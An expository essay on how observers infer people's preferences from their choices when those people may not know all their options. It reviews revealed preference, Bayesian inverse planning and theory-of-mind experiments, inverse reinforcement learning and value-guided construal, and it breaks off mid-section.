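# Inferring what people want from what they do, when they may not know what is possible

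## What does a choice show about what someone wants?

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. They see a colleague take the stairs and suppose that she likes the exercise, or see a guest leave the fish and suppose that he dislikes it. Psychologists study this ability as part of theory of mind, economists rely on it to estimate demand from purchases, and computer scientists try to build it into machines that learn from human behaviour. All of them face the difficulty that a person's actions depend on both what she wants and what she thinks she can do, and an observer sees neither directly.

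Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice wants a cup of coffee. A small bakery sells delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, while at a fast-food franchise she would have to wait in line and overpay for coffee that is only decent. Given the choice, she would go to the bakery every time, however long the walk. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building, and Alice does not know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who knows it is unlocked, and assumes that Alice knows too, concludes that she prefers the franchise.

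The observer's inference is invalid because choosing X shows a preference for X over Y only if the chooser thought Y was possible. Alice might prefer either place, and she might or might not know about the door. Of these four combinations, only one takes her to the bakery, the one where she prefers it and knows the way in. The other three take her to the fast-food counter, so seeing her walk there rules out only one combination, and she might still prefer either place. If the observer assumes that she knew about the door, the same walk shows that she prefers the fast food, but all of the extra certainty comes from the assumption.

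Economists have long relied on a rule that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938, under which a person reveals a preference for x over y when she chooses x although y is also available. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, point out that the rule works only for someone who considers every feasible alternative. In their example, a person using a search engine looks only at the first page of results and picks the best item there, although the item she would have liked most is on a later page. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces the general criticism to Block and Marschak, who observed in 1960 that ordinary choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive.

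### Four ways of not choosing the bakery

An available option is something the actor could do, whether or not she knows it. A considered option is an available option that she has in mind when she chooses. These terms let us distinguish four situations in which Alice ends up at the fast-food place.

| The bakery is ... | Alice's situation | What her walk shows about her taste |
|---|---|---|
| unavailable | Every building around the courtyard is locked, and she knows it. | Nothing |
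| available but unknown | One building is unlocked, and she has never found this out. | Nothing |
| known but not in mind | She cut through the building last month, but today she plans her route along the streets and does not think of it. | Nothing |
| considered and rejected | She thinks of the open door and the bakery behind it, and walks on. | She prefers the fast-food place |

An observer with a good map can see that the courtyard is locked, but he can't use the map to find out whether Alice has never learned of the open door, has forgotten it for the moment, or has thought about it and decided against it. These look the same from across the street, but they call for different responses. Someone who has never heard of the door needs information, someone who has forgotten it needs a reminder, and someone who has decided against the bakery needs neither. Rane and colleagues give the example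 of people who do not apply for federal financial support because they don't know they are eligible. An official who takes the missing applications as a lack of interest will see no reason to tell them they qualify.

Alice's walk does not show that she likes the bakery either. *Filtering Down to Size* (2023) illustrates this with a choice among cars. If the buyer never considered the grey car, we do not know whether she prefers it to the one she chose.

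Real cases do not always fit one row of the table. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a computer buyer who is unaware of a particular machine and unaware that she is overlooking anything. They compare her with a buyer who knows the whole range but inspects only a few models because inspection takes time. The person using the search engine is somewhere between the two, because she knows there is a second page but not what is on it. Alice, too, might suspect that there is a door but think it is probably locked. In that case she has considered the bakery to some extent, and decided against it because she thought she was unlikely to reach it.

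Even the bottom row needs careful reading, because the table still assumes that Alice does not mind the distance. Without that assumption, her walk shows only that she prefers a mediocre coffee nearby to a good one further away. She could also be wrong about what she is choosing. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) discusses Sam, who eats a full spoon of wasabi paste because she believes it is avocado cream. Sam chose the wasabi deliberately, in a sense, but it would be a mistake to infer that she likes eating it by the spoonful.

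Some economists would reject this way of talking. On the view that Beck criticises, a preference in economics is just a pattern in choice, so Alice does prefer fast food in the only sense an economist needs. Choice data are economists' main evidence, and on this view nobody has to guess at what lies behind the choices. Beck answers that predictions will then go wrong. Someone who relied on past choices would expect Sam to reach for the wasabi again, and Alice to keep buying fast-food coffee after a neighbour has told her about the door, and would be wrong about both. A defender could count only the choices that people make with full knowledge, but he would then have to find out what the chooser knew, which is the guess about a hidden state of mind that he wanted to avoid. Beck notes that models of consumer choice usually avoid the problem by assuming that buyers have all the relevant information.

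### Theory of mind, and what it attributes

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. The Open University's *Animal understanding of human goals and intentions* credits Premack and Woodruff (1978) with coining the term in a study of a chimpanzee. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them makes predictions possible.

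Premack and Woodruff showed a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. In one the bananas hung out of reach overhead, and in another a box loaded with cement blocks stood in his way. After each tape Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff favoured the interpretation that Sarah believed the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them.

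They also described a more modest possibility, which they called empathy. Sarah may have understood what the man wanted, put herself in his place, and picked what she would have done. In that case, she attributed a purpose to him but no knowledge of his own. Premack and Woodruff conceded that this first experiment could not decide between the two accounts. Whether or not the empathy account is right about Sarah, it describes Alice's observer rather well. He sees that she wants coffee, but he uses his own knowledge of the doors in place of hers.

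A belief is what a person takes to be true of the world, for instance that the building is locked. A goal is a state of affairs that she acts to bring about, and an intention is what she has decided to do to achieve it. She prefers one thing to another if she would choose it when she could have either. While Alice walks, her goal is a coffee at the fast-food place and her intention is to go down the main street to get it. The observer can infer both correctly from her path and still get her preference wrong, because it concerns a place that was not in her plans.

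### Why one action fits many pairs of belief and desire

Beliefs and desires produce actions only together. In the philosopher Bealer's example, believing that it will rain leads someone to carry an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Likewise, wanting money leads her to do something only if she believes it will bring in money. Donald Davidson called the belief and desire that together explain an action its "primary reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* entry gives the example of flipping a switch, which is explained by a desire and the belief that flipping it turns on the light.

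The observer therefore sees the action but not the belief or the desire behind it. If he attributes a different belief to the person, he can usually still explain the action by attributing a different desire too. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe's *Bayesian models of human action understanding* begins with a woman who is walking down a street, suddenly turns, and runs the other way. She may have realised that she was going in the wrong direction, remembered something she left behind, or seen someone she wants to avoid. Her movement alone doesn't favour any of these explanations over the others.

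Ordinary observers seem to know this. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) showed 31 people a man's route through a small grid of streets. He sets off along the shortest way to a vegetarian café, turns aside shortly before he reaches it, and eats at a doughnut shop, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where he started. To explain this, some participants wrote that he did not know about the closer branch. Others thought that he liked the second branch better, or that he had meant to go to the café but gave in to temptation on the way. Another 40 people saw a man take a long way round to the café, past a noodle shop that was closed. One explanation they offered was that he had wanted noodles and believed the shop was open. This is the reverse of Alice's mistake, because he counted on an option that did not exist.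 The groups were small and the town was simplified, but participants offered ignorance and false belief as explanations, alongside preference, without being prompted to consider them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a set of wants and a "planner", which is whatever turns those wants into behaviour, including all its biases, gaps and false beliefs. They prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner leads from the wants to the behaviour, because a planner could produce that behaviour no matter what the person wants. Alice's walk therefore fits both a love of fast food with good planning and a hatred of fast food with a planner that always picks the worst option. More observation does not help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly how the person behaves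 in every situation. Favouring the simplest explanation does not help either, because the two explanations of Alice's walk are about equally simple to write down.

People can still hope to understand one another despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree in their judgements of one another's irrationality. They take this as a sign that human observers share some assumptions they could not have learned from behaviour alone. These assumptions make it easy to reject the perverse planner and the idea that Alice is looking for the worst coffee in town. They give much less reason to reject the idea that Alice has not noticed a door, since sensible people often fail to notice doors.

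### Alice's streets in symbols

Researchers write these ideas in symbols so that they can use a model of choice in reverse, to infer mental states from actions. This is called inverse planning, and *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) describes it as a standard model of theory of mind.

A state, *s*, is a situation the actor can be in. For Alice, it is her position in the town. An action, *a*, is something she can do there, such as taking a step north. The transition function, *T*, contains all the facts about what is possible in the town. *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* brings her to state *s*′. If she stands in front of the unlocked building and steps forward, the probability that she ends up inside is 1. If the building is locked, the probability is 0, and she stays on the pavement.

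What Alice wants goes into the reward function *R*, where *R*(*s*, *a*) is a number for how much she values doing *a* in *s*. Arriving at the bakery might be worth 3 to her and arriving at the fast-food place 1. Most single steps bring no coffee, so a step gets much of its worth from where it leads:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* · Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *V*(*s*′)

Here *V*(*s*′) is the value of carrying on from the next state, the sum runs over all the states she might reach, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, *π*, is a rule for acting that gives the probability *π*(*a* | *s*) that she takes action *a* in state *s*.

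A perfectly rational Alice would always take the action with the highest *Q*. People slip, so Baker and colleagues use a softer rule:

*π*(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(*β* · *Q*(*s*, *a*))

The probability of an action rises with its value, and *β* sets how steeply. At *β* = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as *β* grows she comes closer to always choosing the most valuable action. An actor who follows this rule is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann-rational" in the technical literature. Suppose Alice's whole trip is a single choice between the bakery, worth 3, and the fast-food place, worth 1. With *β* = 1 she goes to the bakery about 88% of the time, and with *β* = 3 more than 99% of the time.

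Much of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning method that estimates a reward function from observed behaviour, uses the same rule or something close to it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still name the assumption of an approximately optimal human as a big limitation of the method. The problem is that the rule allows only for random slips. If Alice prefers the bakery and knows about the door, she walks to the fast-food place by mistake with a probability of 12%. If she prefers fast food, she walks there with a probability of 88%. One walk therefore favours a preference for fast food by about 7 to 1, and three walks on three mornings favour it by about 400 to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that repeated mistakes distort the inference when an observer assumes noisy rationality.

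Alice's mistake, however, is systematic. She makes it every morning because she plans with the wrong map. Rane and colleagues represent that map as a second transition function, *T̃*, in which every building is solid and no sequence of steps reaches the bakery. They call such a simplified picture of a situation a construal. Evans and colleagues instead represent ignorance by giving the actor a probability that a shop is open. That suits an Alice who wonders about the door and doubts it, whereas *T̃* suits one who never thinks of the door. If Alice plans with *T̃* and always wants coffee, she goes to the fast-food place even if she prefers the bakery, so an observer could watch her for a hundred mornings without learning anything about her taste.

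## How do observers work backwards from actions to goals and beliefs?

In inverse planning, an observer uses the choice rule for Alice's walk in reverse. He lists the goals she might have and works out how a roughly rational person would walk towards each one. He then raises the probability of the goals that would have made her actual walk likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, fixes the size of these changes. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, write it for goals like this:

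*P*(goal | actions, environment) ∝ *P*(actions | goal, environment) · *P*(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer gave to the goal before anyone moved. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal, in this place, would act as the person did. Baker and colleagues compute the likelihood with the soft choice rule. The observer multiplies the two terms for every candidate goal and scales the products so they add up to 1. The scaled products are the posterior, the probabilities the observer should give to the goals after watching.

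### One update on a short path

Suppose a wall separates a man from two places, A and B. He can walk round the top of the wall or go through a gap lower down. Going round takes 10 steps to A and 13 to B, while going through the gap takes 11 to A and 10 to B. Each step lowers his utility by 1, *β* is 1, and the observer initially thinks A and B are equally likely to be his goal.

A man who wants A would go round 73% of the time, because that way is one step shorter, while a man who wants B would go round only 5% of the time, because for him it is three steps longer. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the man goes round, the probability that he is heading for A is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.05), or about 94%.

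If the gap is bricked up, everyone has to go round the wall, whichever place they want to reach. The likelihood of going round is then 1 for both goals, so the observer stays at 50%, even though the man takes exactly the same steps as before. In the first case, all the evidence came from his not using the gap, which is good evidence only if he knew the gap was there. If he thought the wall was solid, the observer should still stay at 50%, and one who assumes he knew about the gap will wrongly reach 94%.

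The man passes the wall and turns towards B. Suppose he could have stepped either way, and his step takes him one unit closer to B and one unit further from A. Under the rule, this step has a probability of 88% if he wants B and 12% if he wants A, so the odds on A fall from about 15 to 1 to about 2 to 1. An observer using the rule would still think he more likely wants A, even though he is now walking away from it.

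### Goals in a maze

Real observers change their minds faster than that. In the first of their three experiments, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people 99 short animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes solid and sometimes with a gap. Participants read that the dots were intelligent aliens who could pass through gaps but not walls. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. When the dot had gone round a wall with a gap in it, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the dot then turned towards B, they quickly switched to favouring B.

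Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with four models of the observer. In one, the observer assumes the dot has a single goal that never changes, as in the arithmetic above. In another, the goal can change occasionally, and in a third, the dot can make a stop on the way to its final goal. The simplest model is a rule of thumb that uses only the most recent move and picks whatever the dot is moving towards. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgments, where 1 is a perfect match.

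| Model of the observer | Judging the goal during the walk | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting a new walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole walk and then judged what the dot had been heading for at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched walks to a goal, some with detours, and judged which of two routes the same dot would take from a new starting point. Baker and colleagues compare this to watching someone go home. Straying a few blocks from the shortest route one evening may mean nothing, but if she passes the same corner whether she is coming from the office or the doctor, she probably has something to do there. Participants likewise became surer that a spot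 was an intended stop when the dot passed through it from several directions.

No single model best matches the participants' answers in all three experiments, so the theory might fit so well only because researchers can choose the kind of goal afterwards. Baker and colleagues reply that observers also make this choice, by settling on the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen. They calculated how well each model explained the dots' movements in each experiment, without using the participants' answers. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the participants' answers. The reply is reasonable, but they offered it to resolve a puzzle in their results and did not test it on new data.

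All four models assume that the dot knows the whole maze, so if it passes by a gap, the observer concludes that it did not want to go through.

### What the walker believes and sees

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) dropped this assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots, one in view and one behind a building. The student sees the Korean truck, walks past it and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, even though that truck never appears in the scene.

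To reach this conclusion, the model starts with many combinations of tastes and expectations and works out how a student with each combination would probably walk. In the model, the student's beliefs depend on what he expected beforehand and what he has seen, which depends on where he has stood. His beliefs and tastes then influence where he walks. The model uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of all the combinations at once, so seeing him turn back changes the probabilities of both his tastes and his expectations.

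Sixteen participants watched such walks and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed was behind the building. Baker and colleagues analysed 73 scenes and left out another five in which the path made no sense for a rational walker, so the results concern only behaviour that has a sensible explanation.

In a second experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood from the path of someone looking for lunch. They knew that he liked cart A best and cart C least, and that A and B might be closed. In one scene, he looks at the north spot, then the west spot, and returns to the north to eat. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that B was in the north and that A was in the west but closed. This conclusion follows from ruling out the alternatives. If the north spot had held C, he would not have settled for it before looking everywhere. If it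 had held A and A was open, he would not have left. And if C had been in the west, he would have gone on to look for A in the east.

Baker and colleagues also tested models with a part missing. In one, the walker already knows where everything is, and in another, walking takes him no effort. A third model leaves out mental states and predicts the ratings from cues such as whether the walker moves towards a truck.

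| Model | Ratings of desires | Ratings of beliefs | Locations of the carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Walker knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

As expected, the model that assumes the student knows everything could not predict judgments about his beliefs at all. It was also worse at predicting judgments about his desires. Someone who assumes that the student knew which trucks had come can't make sense of his trip around the building, and so misjudges what he wanted to eat.

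The figures of 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs compare people's judgments with a model's, so they don't show that people infer beliefs less accurately. The student is a triangle on a screen, with no real beliefs for participants to get right or wrong. Baker and colleagues found that judgments about beliefs are harder to predict. They varied more with small differences in the layout of the scene, whereas judgments about desires hardly changed. The full model's answers about beliefs also varied three times as much as its answers about desires. Testing whether people are worse at inferring beliefs than desires would require studies in which the actor has real beliefs and desires.

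In the full model, anything in the walker's line of sight automatically enters his beliefs. The model can therefore explain why someone doesn't know about an option hidden by a building, but not why someone looks straight at an option and misses it. For example, it can't explain an Alice who walks past the unlocked building's open door every morning without noticing it.

### What costs and forgone options reveal

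The model in which walking costs nothing also did badly, so observers seem to pay attention to effort. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum gave this part of everyday psychology a name in 2016, the "naïve utility calculus". The idea is that people expect others to choose whatever gives them the greatest utility, which here means reward minus cost. If someone chooses *x* over *y*, then

*R*(*x*) − *C*(*x*) ≥ *R*(*y*) − *C*(*y*)

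where *R* is the reward and *C* the cost. It follows that *x* is worth more to her than *y* by at least the extra cost she accepted. If Alice walks ten minutes further to reach the bakery, an observer learns that its coffee is worth at least ten minutes more to her than the fast-food coffee. If she stops at the nearer place, he learns only that the difference is worth less than ten minutes. This assumes again that she had both places in mind. With the soft choice rule, neither conclusion is certain, but a large cost still makes a weak preference unlikely.

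The options a person turns down are informative in the same way. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested this with single choices instead of walks. They gave 85 students 47 cards, each showing the options someone had faced and the one she had chosen, which always included an item X. About half of the students had cards showing sweets, and ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. The others had cards showing electric shocks, and judged how well the person tolerated X.

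If someone takes a bag holding only sweet X and leaves four bags that each hold a different sweet, she probably likes X. If she takes a bag with X and three other sweets and leaves a bag with only one sweet, she may just want more sweets. Jern and colleagues explain the difference with Bayes' rule, in an approach they call inverse decision-making. Nearly everyone would take four sweets over one, whatever they thought of X, so that choice is only weak evidence that she likes X. The first choice is stronger evidence, because few people would take X over four alternatives unless they liked it.

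A simplified example from their paper shows how the evidence grows. Suppose each sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to the person choosing, with a 40% probability that it is worth 2. When she picks X over one other sweet, the probability that X is worth 2 rises to 51%. When she picks X over two others, it rises to 56%. If both bags she is choosing between contain X, it stays at 40%. The observer supplies the list of options, and the calculation cannot correct it. If he counts a bag she never saw, his estimate rises from 51% to 56% without his learning anything.

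The model's order of the cards matched the students' average order almost perfectly for sweets (rank correlation 0.98) and less closely for shocks (0.90). Jern and colleagues also tried a model based only on how likely the choice would be if the person liked X best. For sweets, its correlation was −0.51, so it tended to reverse the students' order. Its main fault was that it left out other explanations for a choice, such as having no other option. The students took this into account and put the cards with a single option at the bottom.

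In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 160 people online to compare pairs of choices. In one pair, one person took sweet X alone and left two single sweets, while another took X with a second sweet and left two bags of two. The second person turned down more sweets, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but she also took more, which suggests a weaker one. An older theory based on separate rules of thumb could not determine which consideration counts for more. The model predicts that the first person likes X slightly more, and the participants' judgments matched this.

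### When the plan itself is bad

So far the actors have planned well, apart from random slips. In a third experiment, Jern and colleagues found that participants did not assume that other people always choose what is best for them. But the soft choice rule does not explain well why a person locks herself out because she did not think about her keys.

Some models allow for such failures. Evans and colleagues, who ran the doughnut shop study, had already built false beliefs and temptation into the planner. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a planner that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed in 2020. The simulated person looks only a limited number of steps ahead, carries out that part of a plan, and then plans again. The paper adds two other kinds of mistake. The person may briefly confuse her goal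 with a similar one, as when she misspells a word, or carry out the wrong action by accident. An observer can often tell these mistakes apart. Someone who turns back for her keys one step from the door seems to have made a slip, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot them when she planned the trip.

In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 walks through mazes that contained three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key worked only once. In one walk, the actor used a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys, and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised that the actor wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although by then the gem was out of reach. A model that explained mistakes only as random slips instead lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one,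 the only gem the actor could still reach without a key.

Across all the walks, the predictions of the model that allowed for planning mistakes correlated with people's judgments at 0.87. The model did slightly worse than simpler ones when the actor only took a few false steps, but far better when the plan itself was bad. In a second experiment, 27 people watched actors stack lettered blocks to spell words. One actor built "paer" and later corrected it. Participants settled on "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack, and stayed confident during the correction.

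These results show that failure can be evidence of what someone wants. An actor who ruins her chances of getting the red gem can still reveal that she was after it. However, Alanqary and colleagues assume that the actor and observer share a correct map of the maze. Their actor fails because she doesn't plan far enough ahead, whereas Alice has the wrong map.

### From separate models to a general theory

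Researchers have built a separate model for each of these situations, so the models for the food trucks and for the keys and gems can't be applied to the sweets. People use the same understanding of other minds in all of these situations. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, argue that a model of one situation is therefore not a model of theory of mind itself, just as a diagram of one circuit is not the theory of electromagnetism.

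Chandra and colleagues propose that a theory of mind is more like a small programming language. The language they discuss, called memo, has words such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses", whereas general-purpose languages such as Python are built around words like "if" and "while". Thinking about a particular person is then like writing a short program in this language, and the program is a probabilistic model of the kind described above. The same few words can express that Alice wants coffee, or that Bob thinks Alice knows about the door. A single network of beliefs, desires and actions can't cover such different cases, because it has a fixed number of parts.

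Chandra and colleagues also want the language to contain only knowledge about minds and to draw on other knowledge when needed. For example, every maze model includes the fact that nobody can walk through walls, but that fact is about the physical world. They also suggest that researchers could state exactly how two theories of mind differ by comparing two languages, such as an adult's and that of a young child who cannot yet represent false beliefs.

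Several laboratories already use the language memo to build models. This does not establish the much stronger claim that memo describes what a typical adult knows about minds. A language can be good for writing models of social reasoning without resembling whatever people have in their heads.

### Do people just use cues?

A sceptic might argue that people rely on learned cues instead of planning in reverse. On this account, people have learned that certain movements go with certain mental states, for instance that someone who reaches for a thing usually wants it. They can then go straight from the movement to the judgment, without any theory of how minds produce actions. Blythe, Todd and Miller proposed rules of this kind in 1999 to explain how people read intentions from motion.

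Some of the results above support the sceptic. In the first maze experiment, the rule that uses only the last move did almost as well as the best model (0.96 against 0.97). In the food-truck experiment, motion cues predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did. Jern and colleagues analysed 39 students in the condition with electric shocks. For 21 of them, a single feature of the choice did better than inverse decision-making, once the researchers had fitted its weight to that student's own ranking.

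The usual reply is that cues do well when every account makes the same prediction. A dot that moves straight towards a goal is moving towards it at every step, so the last move is as good a guide as the whole path. In the mazes, the accounts make different predictions after the dot has gone round a wall with a gap in it. The last-move rule then rates goals A and B about equally, but participants still favoured A because of a route the dot had not taken. With the food trucks, cues were the worst predictor of desires. The cue model also needed ten fitted weights in the first food-truck experiment and 48 new ones in the second, where it still reached only 0.61.

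To test a stronger alternative to inverse decision-making, Jern and colleagues drew up ten features of a choice, such as how many items the person gave up, and let a statistical model weigh them. On choices the model had not been fitted to, its average correlation with people's judgments was 0.77 for sweets and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse decision-making. A method that guards better against overfitting raised the feature model's correlations to 0.85 and 0.88, leaving a clear gap for sweets and almost none for shocks. *Evaluating computational models of preference learning* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2011) reported an earlier comparison that also favoured inverse decision-making.

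Supporters of inverse planning built all of these cue models, and someone who believed in cues might build better ones. Baker and colleagues even suggest that a deep neural network could learn fast shortcuts to the answers that their food-truck model reaches slowly. The stronger argument against simple cues is that observers respond to a gap that the dot did not use and infer a wish for a truck that is not there. Someone could add "there was a shorter way" to the list of cues, but to apply it an observer has to know where the dot might be going and which routes are open, so he would already be doing a good part of the planning.

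Even so, a model can match people's judgments without working the way people do. Baker and colleagues call their theory "computational-level", meaning that it describes the problem observers solve and the answers they reach, but not the steps in between. Their program evaluates every combination of tastes and expectations at once, which soon becomes unmanageable in richer settings. An observer could take a shortcut by starting with no view about what the student expected, inferring the student's tastes from the path, and then using those tastes to guess what the student had expected to find.

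He might also have no theory of planning and instead imagine himself in the student's place. Premack and Woodruff's empathy account of the chimpanzee Sarah was similar, and Baker and colleagues accept that their maze models are as consistent with empathy as with a theory of planning. Averages can also mislead, because most of the correlations compare a model with a group's mean answer, and a group can appear to follow Bayes' rule when its members use different rules of thumb. In the electric-shock condition, the students do seem to have ordered the cards in several ways.

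A model of observers can also be accurate when the observers themselves are wrong. Baker and colleagues point out that people may expect others to act rationally in situations where they do not. Finding a route to food is an old and familiar task that people may well plan efficiently, so the expectation helps an observer there. In other situations it may lead the observer to the wrong conclusion about what someone wants, and a model built on the same expectation will predict that mistake.

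## Why do people miss routes that are in plain view?

In the food-truck model, the student's beliefs include everything in his line of sight. Real people plan with far less than they can see. A woman crossing her living room to answer the door thinks about the couch in her way and probably not about the lamp in the corner, although both are in full view. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) proposes a theory called value-guided construal, in which people keep a detail in mind when the improvement to their plan outweighs the mental effort.

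In older theories of planning, a person has the whole problem in mind and saves effort by looking only a few moves ahead, or only at promising moves. Ho and colleagues add that she can also save effort by keeping only part of the problem in mind, as a chess player does when she thinks about one part of the board. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses this theory to infer from people's driving what they attended to. In its example of overtaking on a highway, the driver has to consider the car in front and the one in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the roadside.

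### What a detail costs

A construal *c* is a selection from all the facts about what would happen if the person did this or that, for instance that walking into the couch would stop her. Ho and colleagues give each selection a "value of representation":

VOR(*c*) = *U*(plan from *c*) − |*c*|

Here |*c*| is the number of details in the selection, so each detail carries a penalty of one unit. *U* is how well the resulting plan works in the real world, which may differ from what she expects. If she leaves the couch out of the selection and plans to pull the coffee table across the room, she expects the plan to go smoothly, but *U* includes her backing into the couch.

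Suppose Alice wants to reach a tram stop on the far side of a long building in as few steps as possible. The route round the building takes 12 steps, and the route through a passage in it takes 8. In maze experiments, researchers call such an opening in a block a notch.

| What Alice has in mind | What happens | Details | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | She plans to walk straight ahead and gets stuck at a wall | 0 | Very low |
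| A solid building | She walks 12 steps | 1 | −13 |
| A building with a notch | She walks 8 steps | 2 | −10 |

Keeping the notch in mind takes as much effort as one step, so it is worth doing only if the notch saves more than one. It saves four, so Alice should think of it. If it saved only one, both ways of seeing the building would be worth −13.

Ho and colleagues assume that people choose among construals by the same kind of soft rule that the earlier models used for actions, but they made the rule very steep. A construal that is one unit better than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so oversights should be rare under this rule.

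If people follow this formula, Alice's failure to think of the unlocked door is evidence that she has little to gain by going to the bakery. Suppose, as before, that the bakery is worth 3 to her and the fast-food place 1, and ignore the distance. Thinking of the door gains her 2 and the formula subtracts 1 for it, so if she followed the formula exactly, she would think of the door. She would leave it out only if the bakery were less than one unit better. An observer who took her walk as a sign of her taste would then be partly right after all, to a degree that depends on how closely people follow the formula.

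### What people remember of a maze

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through twelve mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Every maze had a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles in a new arrangement. The whole maze was visible from the start. After each maze, participants saw the obstacles highlighted one at a time and rated how aware they had been of each one on an 8-point scale.

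Ho and colleagues calculated how likely an ideal planner would be to include each of the 84 obstacles in a construal. They split the obstacles by whether this probability was above one half, and separately by whether people's average awareness rating was above the midpoint of the scale. The two splits largely agreed, with an effect size of 0.52, which is usually considered large. In a finer analysis, an obstacle whose probability was one standard deviation higher got an awareness rating about 0.13 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase was similar, at 0.115, for another 162 people who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles disappeared when they took their first step.

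People might simply remember the obstacles they passed. To rule this out, Ho and colleagues designed four mazes with obstacles that stood far from the best route but still mattered to the choice of route. After each maze, 78 participants saw a green and a yellow obstacle and had to say which one had been in the maze and how confident they were. Other participants rated their awareness of the obstacles, as before.

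Two more groups answered the same recall questions without having planned anything. In one, 88 people looked at the mazes simply as patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear. Each person saw a maze for as long as one of the original participants had studied it. In the other, 80 people followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along a route that an original participant had taken. If what people remember depended only on looking at a maze or moving through it, the theory should explain nothing more once the analysis included these groups' answers.

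| What participants reported | Effect of the theory's prediction | Effect after allowing for looking and moving |
|---|---|---|
| Which obstacle was there | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| Awareness of the obstacle | 0.175 | 0.054 |

The theory still predicted correct recall, confidence and awareness. The effect on correct recall hardly changed. On the log-odds scale normally used for right-or-wrong answers, an effect of 0.58 means that the odds of a correct answer rise by nearly 80% for each standard deviation in the theory's prediction. The effects on confidence and awareness shrank by more than half, so a good part of what people report being aware of may come from looking at the maze and moving through it.

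Memory is an indirect way to find out what someone had in mind while planning, so another version of the task hid each obstacle until the participant moved the mouse over it. People tended to uncover the obstacles that an ideal planner would include, and to look at them for longer. Ho and colleagues also compared their theory, value-guided construal, with ten other explanations, such as how close an obstacle was to the route or how often a planner would run into it while mentally trying out routes. For each of nine measures, they combined all eleven explanations in one statistical model. Removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most for every measure.

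### How does anyone know what to leave out?

With seven obstacles there are 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues' program worked out a route for each one and compared the results to find what an ideal planner would have in mind. They did not claim that people make this comparison, and they left open how anyone gets close to the ideal.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a paradox. To be sure that a detail is safe to ignore, a planner has to compare her plan with one that takes everything into account, which is more work than just keeping everything in mind. Alice would have to work out the route through the notch before she could decide that the notch is not worth thinking about.

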